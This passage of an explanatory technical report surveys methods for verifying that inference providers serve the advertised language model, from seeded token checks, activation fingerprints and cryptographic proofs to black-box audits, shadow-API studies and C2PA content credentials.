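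Thinking Machines' batch-invariant kernels made matrix multiplication about 20% slower. In a full test with an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 requests took 62% longer (42 seconds instead of 26), although Thinking Machines had put little effort into making the kernels fast. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the batch-invariant kernels it built for its V4 models.

Batch-invariant kernels make results match exactly only if the provider and the verifier use the same hardware and software. A customer comparing several providers can't expect this, so the check has to tolerate small differences.

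### Checking each token with a shared seed

Token-DiFR, the main method from Karvonen and colleagues, tolerates rounding differences but leaves a dishonest provider little freedom. It relies on the way serving software makes random choices. The model gives every possible token a logit, a raw score that is higher for more probable tokens. The software adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total:

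zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which gives each token exactly the intended probability of having the highest total. A program calculates the noise from a starting number called the seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce the noise.

Suppose the provider claims that it sampled token c, while token v has the highest total in the verifier's calculation. The score for that position is:

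score = min(z(v) − z(c), Δ)

The cap Δ keeps one extreme token from dominating the result. Serving software often rules out very improbable tokens before sampling. If the provider claims a token that the verifier's copy would have ruled out, that token's score is Δ.

The following example uses invented numbers, with a temperature of 1 and three candidates for the next token.

| Candidate | Logit | Noise | Total | Score if the provider claims it |
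|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queens | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| New | 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Brooklyn | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 |

"Queens" has the highest logit, but the noise makes "New" the verifier's choice. If the provider claims "Queens", the gap is only 0.2, which a rounding difference could explain. The gap for "Brooklyn" is 2.4, which is much more suspicious. Without the seed, the verifier would have little reason to object to "Brooklyn", because the model should produce it about 3% of the time.

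In the researchers' tests of Llama 3.1 8B, when an honest provider used the same type of GPU as the verifier, only about one token in 10,000 scored above 1.9. When the provider used a copy of the model with weights quantized to 4 bits, one token in 100 scored above 1.0. The 4-bit copy chose the same token as the verifier 92% of the time. A single token is therefore weak evidence, so the verifier averages the scores of hundreds or thousands of tokens.

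To find out what average is normal, the verifier first generates text with the correct model on trusted machines, using the range of GPUs and software that an honest provider might have. They score this text in the same way and set a threshold that, for example, only 1% of honest batches exceed. Choosing the cap Δ well could reduce the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five. A lower cap worked better for detecting quantization, and a higher one for bugs that affect only a few tokens.

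### How many tokens the check needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested two models with 8 billion parameters each and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. They report that over 98% of an honest provider's tokens match the verifier's. The two smaller models matched on about 99% of tokens in every honest setup, but Qwen3-30B-A3B sometimes fell below 98%. It matched on 97% when the provider used an A100 and the verifier an H200, and on 95% when the provider used different serving software from the verifier.

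The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three to check. The scores are a version of the AUC that counts only thresholds with a false positive rate below 1%, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. The "cache" stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

| What the provider changed | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
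|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Quantized the weights to 4 bits | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Quantized the cache to 8 bits | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Set the temperature to 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The paper's main result is an ordinary AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens. When few false alarms are allowed, the score at 300 tokens is 0.98, so a careful verifier would want closer to 1,000 tokens.

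The method missed the temperature change because it affected token choices less than a difference in GPU type did. A server with the verifier's GPU type but the wrong temperature chose the same token as the verifier 99% of the time, compared with 97% for the A100 at the correct temperature. When the provider and verifier used the same GPU type and software and split the model across GPUs in the same way, the method could detect the change from a few thousand tokens.

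A plain average can also miss a rare fault. The researchers simulated a bug that replaced 1% of tokens with a random choice between the two most probable ones. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging didn't detect the bug, but when they counted only the most extreme 0.01% of scores, they detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. An average over thousands of tokens tests the service as a whole, so someone who altered a single answer might escape notice.

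When the provider won't share seeds, a verifier can use cross-entropy, the average of −log P over the provider's tokens, where P is the probability that the verifier's copy of the model gives each token. Cross-entropy detected the temperature change on mixed hardware, but it needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens to detect faults such as quantization. A provider can also easily evade the test by adjusting the temperature. A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B normally has a higher cross-entropy than the original, but lowering the copy's temperature to 0.89 brought its cross-entropy down to the original's level. The cross-entropy test then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the substitution.

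### Checking live providers at temperature 0

At temperature 0 the software adds no noise, so the verifier doesn't need a seed. Anyone with an open model's weights can therefore check a provider without its cooperation. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues collected about 500,000 tokens from each of five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's results were close to those of the original 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of an 8-bit copy, as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference.

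A high score shows only that something differs from the reference, so those three companies didn't necessarily serve a worse model. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably accounts for much of their difference. Someone has to investigate a high score to find its cause.

A dishonest provider could also serve the correct model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one for everything else. To check ordinary requests, customers need the provider to disclose its sampling method and let them set the seed. A provider that chose the seed itself could try many and keep whichever answer it preferred. The ICML 2026 version of *DiFR* points out that, with shared seeds, a verifier can check any logged request later.

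Some providers speed up their service with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. Checking these outputs would require the provider to record how it arrived at each token. Karvonen and colleagues outline such a check but haven't tested it.

### Fingerprints of the model's calculations

Two copies of a model can make slightly different calculations and still choose the same token. A verifier can detect such differences sooner by comparing activations instead of tokens. The full activations would take too much storage, so the provider sends a small fingerprint of them with its answer. The verifier runs the model on the same text and compares its own activations with the fingerprint.

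TOPLOC, the scheme from Ong and colleagues, uses the activations of the last layer. Every 32 tokens, the provider finds the 128 largest values, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. It then calculates a polynomial that maps each value's position in the list of activations to the value itself. The polynomial's 128 coefficients encode both the values and their positions, and the whole fingerprint takes up 258 bytes. The verifier finds the 128 largest values in its own calculation, evaluates the polynomial at their positions, and checks that the results are close enough to its own values.

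In tests on three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, TOPLOC detected every model substitution. It also detected hidden system prompts that told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement, avoid discussing poverty or praise tacos. It raised no false alarms when the provider and verifier used different GPUs or attention kernels. However, the difference between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic was small, and Ong and colleagues expect a verifier might need the same hardware and attention kernels as the provider to detect it reliably.

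Activation-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations differently. The provider and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, which reduces thousands of activations to a few numbers. If a is the provider's list of activations and b is the verifier's, the score is:

d = ‖Pa − Pb‖

Random projections of this kind approximately preserve distances, so a large d means the original activations differed too. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, while Token-DiFR needed about 300. Four tokens gave perfect scores even at a very low false alarm rate.

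Activation-DiFR also needed less data than TOPLOC. Detecting an 8-bit cache in Llama 3.1 8B almost perfectly required the provider to send an average of 0.31 bytes per token with Activation-DiFR and 0.63 with TOPLOC. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed hardware, the figures were 7.25 and 32 bytes.

A fingerprint shows that the provider ran the advertised model on the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could generate an answer with a small model, or have a person write it, then run the advertised model over the finished text and send a genuine fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this.

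Karvonen and colleagues argue that such a provider would save nothing, because it would still have to run the full model. But they also estimate that processing a finished text costs several times less than generating it, so the provider could still save money if the small model were cheap enough to run. Someone who wants to change what an answer says may not care about the cost. A verifier can also use Token-DiFR, which tests whether the model would have sampled those tokens with that seed.

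### Recomputing every bit

Cankaya argues that verifiers don't need to accept approximate matches. Apart from a few kernels that add numbers in an unpredictable order, the results depend on facts that a provider can record:

1. The type of GPU.
2. The exact weights, in the number format the provider uses.
3. How the provider divides the model among GPUs.
4. The versions of all the software, including any custom kernels.
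5. The batch size at each step.

Only the batch size varies while the service is running, and recording it adds one whole number per step. If the server mixes prompt reading with token generation, it also has to record each request's stage and length. The provider then hashes a set of activations from late in the calculation. These depend on nearly everything the model calculated before them, so the verifier can recompute the hash and get a pass or fail.

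The verifier doesn't need the same GPUs as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how four types of NVIDIA GPU round numbers, then tested it against real GPUs running parts of Qwen3-4B. In one test of an attention block with a 4,000-token text, all 71 million values matched bit for bit. The main failure was on the H100 with a 100-token text, where NVIDIA's library used a proprietary kernel that the program couldn't imitate, and 38% of the values in one step differed.

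If a provider misreports 0.1% of its answers, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of containing at least one of them. In Cankaya's example, each text is 6,000 tokens long and the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Recomputing the sample would take about three server processors a full day, or at least 30 processors once the extra work of imitating a GPU is included. These processor counts are estimates, because Cankaya ran the program only on a 4-billion-parameter model.

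Exact recomputation can expose changes that approximate checks miss. Cankaya replayed outputs on a different type of GPU and allowed for rounding. Switching between two 4-bit formats produced differences 21 to 27 times the normal difference between GPUs, but a change in batch size was indistinguishable from the normal difference. This matters because a changed batch size could be a sign that a data centre is secretly doing extra work alongside its declared requests, one of the dangers Cankaya wants to address. If the operator used batch-invariant kernels, however, batch size wouldn't affect the outputs, so even an exact check couldn't reveal the change.

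For a customer checking an open model, the statistical approach is more practical because it works across different machines and requires little or nothing from the provider. Exact recomputation suits an inspector with the power to demand detailed logs, for example under an international agreement. It can also test a single answer, whereas Token-DiFR may need a thousand tokens. But Cankaya's program covers only NVIDIA GPUs and doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models. The five records also don't cover random sampling, so the verifier still needs the seed and the sampling settings.

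### Cryptographic proofs of an answer

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check an answer without rerunning the model or having its weights. Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for language models. Karvonen and colleagues quote figures from 2024 and 2025 of 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model and 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter one. They also repeat an estimate by Ong and colleagues that a 2,000-token answer would take weeks, assuming a separate proof for every token. As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) called these proofs infeasible for large models.

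Newer systems are much faster, partly because they prove many tokens together. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, or about 23 milliseconds per token. The paper compares Sable with Anthropic's FlashProve system.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, which uses 16 of its 401 billion parameters for each token |
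| Proving time per token | 23 ms | 9 ms |
| Text length | Up to 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Size of the proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 19 MB per request |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| Covers random sampling | Yes | No |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. At public GPU prices, the proof adds about 6 cents to a 4,096-token request, which is too expensive to do for every chatbot reply but affordable for a random sample. Checking a proof takes 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core, depending on the model.

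FlashProve is faster per token, but by default each proof checks only one token, the most probable one to follow a given text. An optional setting checks every token of an answer against a looser standard. If a provider cuts an answer short, the proof still passes as a proof of the shorter answer. Sable's proofs cover every generated token and the rule for when to stop.

Both systems replace the model's floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers, so that every calculation has one correct result. The provider has to serve this whole-number version, because the proof doesn't apply to the original. On Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most probable token as the original at only 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. The effect on ordinary tasks may be small, because whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals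 on a test of general knowledge and another of school mathematics.

Some published speeds are projections. For example, *NanoZK* (2026) estimates a time of about two minutes for GPT-2 on GPUs, based on tests of smaller networks on ordinary processors.

### Who can check a model with secret weights

All the recomputation methods require the model's weights, so for a closed model, only the developer and anyone it trusts with a copy can use these methods. The developer can check its own servers for faults, as well as those of a cloud company that runs the model on its behalf. An outside auditor could do the same under a confidentiality agreement.

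Customers of a closed model could instead rely on proofs that hide the weights. The developer publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them, and each proof shows that the committed weights produced the result. Sable isn't suitable for this because each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak them. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes this kind of limit by checking the weights inside a second, outer proof. The provider must store at least 32 bytes of encoded data per parameter, or about 13 terabytes for a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick.

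As with an attested hash, customers can't tell whether an outside laboratory tested the committed weights unless the laboratory computes and publishes the same commitment.

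## Testing a remote model from its answers alone

Most customers send text to a remote model and get text back through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The provider may be running the advertised model, a cheaper one, a compressed copy, or the right model with the wrong settings. Attestation and recomputation with a shared seed can reveal such changes, but both need the provider's help. Without it, customers can only compare the answers with those from a copy of the advertised model that they trust.

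### Kimi K2 on other companies' servers

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and other companies sell access to them. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a public test of these vendors, reports significant differences in their tool calls. A tool call is a model's request for other software to do something, such as search the web or add a meeting to a calendar. Customers often choose a vendor for its speed and price, and can overlook differences in accuracy.

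The test sends the same conversations to each vendor and checks whether the vendor's copy calls a tool when Moonshot's own service does. EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, an adaptation of the test, measures the agreement with an F1 score:

similarity = 2B / (2B + V + M)

B is the number of requests on which both services called a tool, V the number on which only the vendor's copy did, and M the number on which only Moonshot's did. Suppose Moonshot's service calls a tool on 1,286 of 4,000 requests, and a vendor's copy calls one on 900 of those and on 200 others. Then B is 900, V is 200 and M is 386, so the similarity is 1,800 ÷ 2,386, or 75%. Moonshot ran its November 2025 tests at temperature 1.0, where a model can respond differently to the same request, so even a faithful copy would probably score below 100%.

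A vendor can score low without cheating. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run K2 with the vLLM serving program. Moonshot's two official services had made 1,286 and 1,301 tool calls on 4,000 requests each, with no formatting errors. Tool calling was broken at first in the engineer's setup even though it used the official weights, so the likely cause was the software or its settings.

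Moonshot later released a broader set of tests with its K2.6 model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that many of the odd benchmark scores users had reported came from wrong sampling settings, but that Moonshot found widespread differences between its own service and other companies'. The new tests first check that the vendor enforces the right settings, then cover image reading, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The long answers can reveal compression damage and cache faults that don't show up in short ones. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

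### Three bugs at Anthropic

A developer can also serve its own model badly without noticing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour two days later.
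- From 25 August, a faulty setting sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- Also on 25 August, new code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug that could remove the most probable token from consideration. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't open the investigation that found the bugs until late that month. It finished rolling back the last faulty code on its own service on 12 September and correcting the routing on every platform on 18 September. Its usual evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and that these bugs alone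 caused the problems.

Hashing the weights would not have exposed the two bugs in token selection. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve customers.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Since honest copies of a model can give different answers, an auditor can test whether two sets of answers look like samples from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a test of this kind:

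1. The auditor sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy, and collects several answers to each.
2. A program measures how similar each pair of answers to the same prompt is, for example by counting the positions at which both have the same character.
3. It calculates the difference D between the two sets:

   D = average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the provider's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

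4. It mixes the answers, divides them at random into two new sets and recalculates D, many times over.
5. If the original D is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

The test needs only text from each source, so an auditor checking a reseller of a closed model can use the developer's official service as the reference. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services running Llama models and flagged 11.

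The test rarely detects compression. When Cai and colleagues tried it on quantized copies of smaller models, it usually detected them about 5% of the time and never more than 20%. A test with a 5% false positive rate would flag honest copies about 5% of the time too. They also found large differences between copies of the same model at reputable providers.

### Ranking each answer

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, needed only one answer from the provider for each prompt. The auditor generates about 100 answers to the same prompt with a trusted copy. For every answer, including the provider's, the auditor looks up how highly the trusted copy ranks each token and averages the logarithms of the ranks. The provider's answer then gets a position among the reference answers:

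u = (number of reference answers with a lower score + a random share of any ties) / 100

If the provider runs the same model, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A value of 0.97 for one prompt is therefore little evidence of a different model, but if the values for hundreds of prompts cluster near 1, the provider's model is producing tokens to which the trusted copy assigns low probability. A standard statistical test measures how far the values depart from an even spread.

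The prompts can be ordinary questions, so a provider would have trouble recognising the audit. But the auditor needs the reference model's token ranks, which usually means having the weights. Karvonen and colleagues point out that many different sets of answers can have the same statistics, so both this test and Gao and colleagues' allow a dishonest provider more freedom than a shared seed does.

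### Hidden system prompts

Honest providers also change a model's answers by choosing different temperatures, penalising repeated words, or adding a system prompt that the customer never sees. Wang and colleagues compared the number of prompt tokens that 75 services reported with the number their official chat templates should produce. The counts differed for 44% of the services, and in some cases the extra tokens came from a hidden system prompt.

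To measure the effect, they took five small models and changed only the system prompt, using a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant.", or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. The weights stayed the same, so every rejection in these 15 cases was a false alarm about the model's identity. Gao and colleagues' test gave ten false alarms and the rank-based test gave eight. With the single space, Gao and colleagues' test rejected three of the five models.

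Given these false alarms, some of the 11 Llama services may have been running the right weights with an unexpected prompt.

### When the provider swaps only some answers

A provider could also send most requests to the advertised model and the rest to a cheaper one. If it swaps 10%, an audit of 200 requests will contain about 20 substituted answers. Let A be the genuine model's average score on some measure and B the substitute's:

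average of the mixture = 0.9A + 0.1B = A + 0.1(B − A)

The average moves by only a tenth of the full difference. The number of samples needed to detect a small shift grows with the inverse square of its size, so the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many requests as for a complete swap. Using the measure D doesn't reduce that number, because D is a squared distance and falls to a hundredth of its full value.

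Counting unusual answers can work much better. Suppose half of the substitute's answers have a feature that the genuine model's answers almost never have. If the substitute handles 10% of requests, one answer in 20 will have the feature, and 60 requests give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This works only if such a feature exists, and a substitute closely related to the genuine model may not have one.

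### Allowing for honest settings

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, combined this kind of count with an allowance for honest differences. Their auditor has the advertised model's weights and uses them to measure how surprising each of the provider's answers is:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is −log P for the token at position t, so an improbable token gives a high value. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of sₜ under the model's distribution at that position. A typical answer has a z near 0.

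A higher temperature makes all of a provider's answers somewhat more surprising. The auditor therefore recalculates the scores at 151 temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the temperature where the scores add up to nearly zero. This removes most of the shift that affects the whole batch, while individual answers from another model still stand out. The auditor then counts the answers with a z above 3.

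To set the threshold, the auditor runs the advertised model with 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. For each combination, they find the count that honest audits exceed only 5% of the time, then use the highest of these counts. Leaving out a common setting can cause false alarms. Without the combinations that penalise repetition, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits with short answers, probably because that service applies such a penalty.

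Mei and colleagues simulated partial swaps by mixing real answers from substitute models with genuine ones they generated themselves. The table shows how often the test detected a 10% swap using 200 requests. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, served by another company | 33% | 69% |
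| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, served by its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 cases. The other three all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model, as the substitute. For long answers from its developer's service, the rate stayed at or below 7% even when the substitute supplied a quarter of 400 answers. The same model was much easier to detect when another company served it, so the test may partly be detecting how a company serves the substitute.

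Under the same conditions with short answers, the tests from Gao and colleagues and from Zhu and colleagues never detected a 10% swap with the main substitute for either model. Mei and colleagues had adapted both tests and set the thresholds to tolerate the full range of honest settings, which neither test was designed to do.

Their own test also fails to flag some changes a customer might object to. When the answers were short, it almost never flagged services that used 4-bit weights. It flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

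### How many honest providers would be accused

Mei and colleagues measured false positive rates on 26 services, and the highest was 6.9%. They classified these services as honest based on the services' documentation and a brief test of whether each one applied the temperature setting, but they had no proof of what the services were running.

If all 26 had that rate, one round of audits would produce nearly two false accusations, but most had rates close to zero. The individual rates add up to about 0.08 false accusations per round, so an auditor who tested all 26 every month would expect about one a year.

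That accusation would probably be against one of the few services with unusual settings. In the tests with long answers, one Gemma provider accounted for most of the total. A second audit with new prompts would help, because a provider with a 6.9% rate would fail two independent audits only about 0.5% of the time.

### Setting the number of requests in advance

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents an audit called IRIS, which prompts models for random numbers or strings. Models are bad at randomness, and each has its own biases, such as favouring certain digits. Before sending any requests to the suspect provider, IRIS calculates how many it will need.

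The auditor first collects such strings from a trusted service and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. The auditor then uses a small trial to measure how quickly the errors fall as the number of answers grows, and chooses the number of requests accordingly. The method doesn't need the model's weights.

In tests with commercial models, the typical number of requests needed to separate honest from mixed traffic, with an AUC of 0.95, was about:

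| Share of traffic swapped | Requests |
|---|---|
| 5% | 64 |
| 10% | 32 |
| 20% | 16 |
| 40% | 8 |

Halving the share of swapped traffic doubles the number of requests needed, as expected when the auditor can count distinctive answers. But an AUC of 0.95 is too weak a basis for an accusation. In a stricter test with 80 requests, 30% of the traffic swapped and a false positive rate of 1.7%, IRIS detected 85% of swaps on average. That average covers 218 of the 272 pairs of models. The researchers left out the other 54, many of them closely related models, because they were too hard to tell apart.

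IRIS can also estimate the share of traffic swapped, with an average bias of about four percentage points when it has seen the substitute before. But it may raise an alarm even when a company is serving the right model. It distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of companies serving the same open model, which the researchers attribute to differences in compression and GPU software.

### Looking at tool choices

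Wang and colleagues' own test, AgentProv, examines which tool a model chooses when several would do the job. For example, the auditor asks for an email to be sent and offers tools for Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They shuffle the order of the tools and give them similar descriptions, so the choice depends mainly on the model's habits. The full test uses 20 such situations and repeats each 50 times, for a total of 1,000 requests. If p and q are the shares of all requests in which the trusted and suspect models chose a given tool, the difference is:

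T = Σ(p − q)²

The auditor shuffles the results to see how large T would be by chance, as in Gao and colleagues' test. AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs formed from 36 models and never rejected a model compared with itself. In the 15 tests with hidden system prompts, it gave one false alarm. That is far better than the text-based tests, but 15 tests are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely.

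A customer may not want a test that ignores the system prompt, because a hidden instruction there to recommend a product is itself an integrity problem. AgentProv could easily miss such an instruction if the model's tool choices stayed the same. The test is also poor at detecting partial swaps. It missed GPT-4o-mini being substituted for GPT-4o when half the requests still went to the genuine model, and GPT-5.4-mini being substituted for GPT-5.4 when 40% did. It would almost certainly miss a swap affecting only 10% of requests.

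The tests need different things from a trusted reference:

| Test | What the auditor needs | Can it check a reseller of a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Several answers to each prompt from a trusted source | Yes |
| Rank-based uniformity test | About 100 reference answers per prompt, and the model's token ranks | Only if the official service reveals enough about token probabilities |
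| API-TAIL | The model's weights | No |
| IRIS | Random strings from a trusted source and from likely substitutes | Yes |
| AgentProv | Tool choices from a trusted source | Yes |

### Resold access to closed models

Some companies resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without saying how they obtain it, often to customers in countries where the developer doesn't sell. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 of these "shadow APIs", which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints (eight models from each of three popular services).

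The main tool was LLMmap, which sends a set of chosen questions and matches the answers to the closest model in a database of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised, including two advertised as GPT-5 that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Another three (12.5%) matched the right model but were unusually far from the official version.

To check the method, the researchers set up three honest endpoints and three dishonest ones. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time and missed dishonest ones 5% of the time. At a 3% error rate, fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints would be wrongly flagged on average, so errors are unlikely to explain all 11 mismatches. Four endpoints matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which doesn't look like cost-cutting.

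Zhang and colleagues also ran Gao and colleagues' test, which found a statistically significant difference from the official services in 40 of 66 comparisons. Hidden system prompts may account for some of these differences, so the differences are weaker evidence of substitution than the matches with a specific other model.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show why customers should check quality as well as identity. All three endpoints matched the right model, but on a set of medical exam questions they scored about 37%, compared with 84% for the official service. The researchers suspect that the resellers had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. An endpoint's price didn't predict how much accuracy it lost. The tests took place between September and December 2025 and covered only three of the 17 services, so the 45.83% is not an estimate for the whole market.

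### Updates, routing and providers that recognise a test

A developer may change a closed model without announcing it. If an auditor compares a reseller's answers today with official answers from last month, an ordinary update can look like a substitution. The auditor should collect both sets at the same time and request a dated version of the model if the developer offers one.

Customers who buy directly from the developer have a harder problem, because the official service is usually the only reference. They can save old answers and look for changes, but can't easily tell an update from a fault. Sometimes another company also serves the model with the developer's permission, so customers can compare the two services. Such a comparison might have revealed Anthropic's two token-selection bugs, which didn't affect Amazon's or Google's platforms.

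Routing can also hide a fault from an auditor. When Anthropic's first bug affected 0.8% of requests, an auditor would have needed about 370 independent requests for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. But the requests were not independent, because Anthropic's system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server. An auditor using one account might have seen no bad answers while another user saw many. Auditors can reduce this risk by spreading requests over several accounts and days. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a few checks daily or every few thousand requests, since a reseller can change its source at any time.

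A provider that recognises an audit can answer it with the genuine model and serve everyone else a cheaper one. Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider that knew exactly how it worked. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices, and the small model passed in situations it had trained on but failed in new ones. They therefore recommend keeping some questions private and replacing them regularly. New questions won't help if the provider recognises the auditor's account, so the requests should also come from accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts.

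## Marking outputs so that their origin and later changes can be checked

Someone who receives a saved AI image or an answer pasted into an email usually can't inspect the server that produced it or query the model, so any evidence of its origin has to accompany the output. The provider can attach a signed record to a file or build a hidden pattern, called a watermark, into the content.

### Signed records attached to files

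Content Credentials are signed records of where a file came from and what people have done to it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers, news agencies and AI companies, maintains the standard. C2PA (2026) dates version 2.3 to January of that year. C2PA calls each record a manifest, although it describes one file instead of listing many. For an AI-generated image, the process is:

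1. The provider's software writes statements about the image, such as which program made it and whether that program used AI.
2. It computes a hash of the image and adds it to the statements.
3. It signs the result with a secret key and can add a trusted timestamp, so that people can still verify the signature years later.
4. It attaches the manifest to the file.

C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification bases trust on the identity of the signer, so the recipient's software has several checks to make. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), explains that the software looks for a manifest, verifies its signature, looks for the signer's certificate on a list of trusted signers, and compares the file's hash with the one in the manifest. When The Washington Post generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, the video's credential included the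 phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI", according to a copy of the newspaper's article in the AI Incident Database.

If someone changes the image, the hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports the standard avoids this by signing a new manifest for the edited version. C2PA recommends signing one only at significant moments, such as when a user exports the finished file. If the software removes an earlier statement, the new manifest records the removal.

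Other software can lose the record by accident. According to *Preserving C2PA Manifests Across the Media Production Workflow*, a guide from the certificate vendor SSL.com, converting a video to another format can strip the manifest, and encrypting the video for copy protection can break its link to the manifest. A recipient who finds no manifest learns very little, because most files never had one.

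### Finding a record that has gone missing

A provider can keep a copy of each manifest in a database and give the recipient a way to find it. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), written with agencies from Australia, Canada and the UK, describes two aids for this: an invisible watermark, which can carry a reference number, and a fingerprint, here meaning a perceptual hash.

Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results that a recipient could get from the manifest, the watermark and the fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence. In each of these, either the attached manifest is valid and its hash matches, or the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly.

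If the watermark leads to a manifest but the hashes differ, the recipient knows where the image probably came from but not what has changed. The change could be harmless, like the recompression that caused many of the mismatches in the image datasets described earlier. Young and colleagues suggest showing the public only high-confidence results and leaving the rest to investigators.

Even a valid credential can contain a false statement. Someone with a stolen certificate could sign an AI-generated picture as a photograph, and the picture would pass verification until the certificate's owner reported the theft. Ordinary cameras and phones that sign files offline are especially vulnerable, because the person holding the device may be able to tamper with it. Version 2.3 lets a certificate show how secure the signing device was.

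An accurate credential can also mislead. If somebody uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a real photograph, the credential will correctly record the use of AI, but a website that displays only "AI-modified" will make the photograph look fake. Young and colleagues recommend showing which part of the picture changed, with a thumbnail of the original where possible.

### Which platforms read the records

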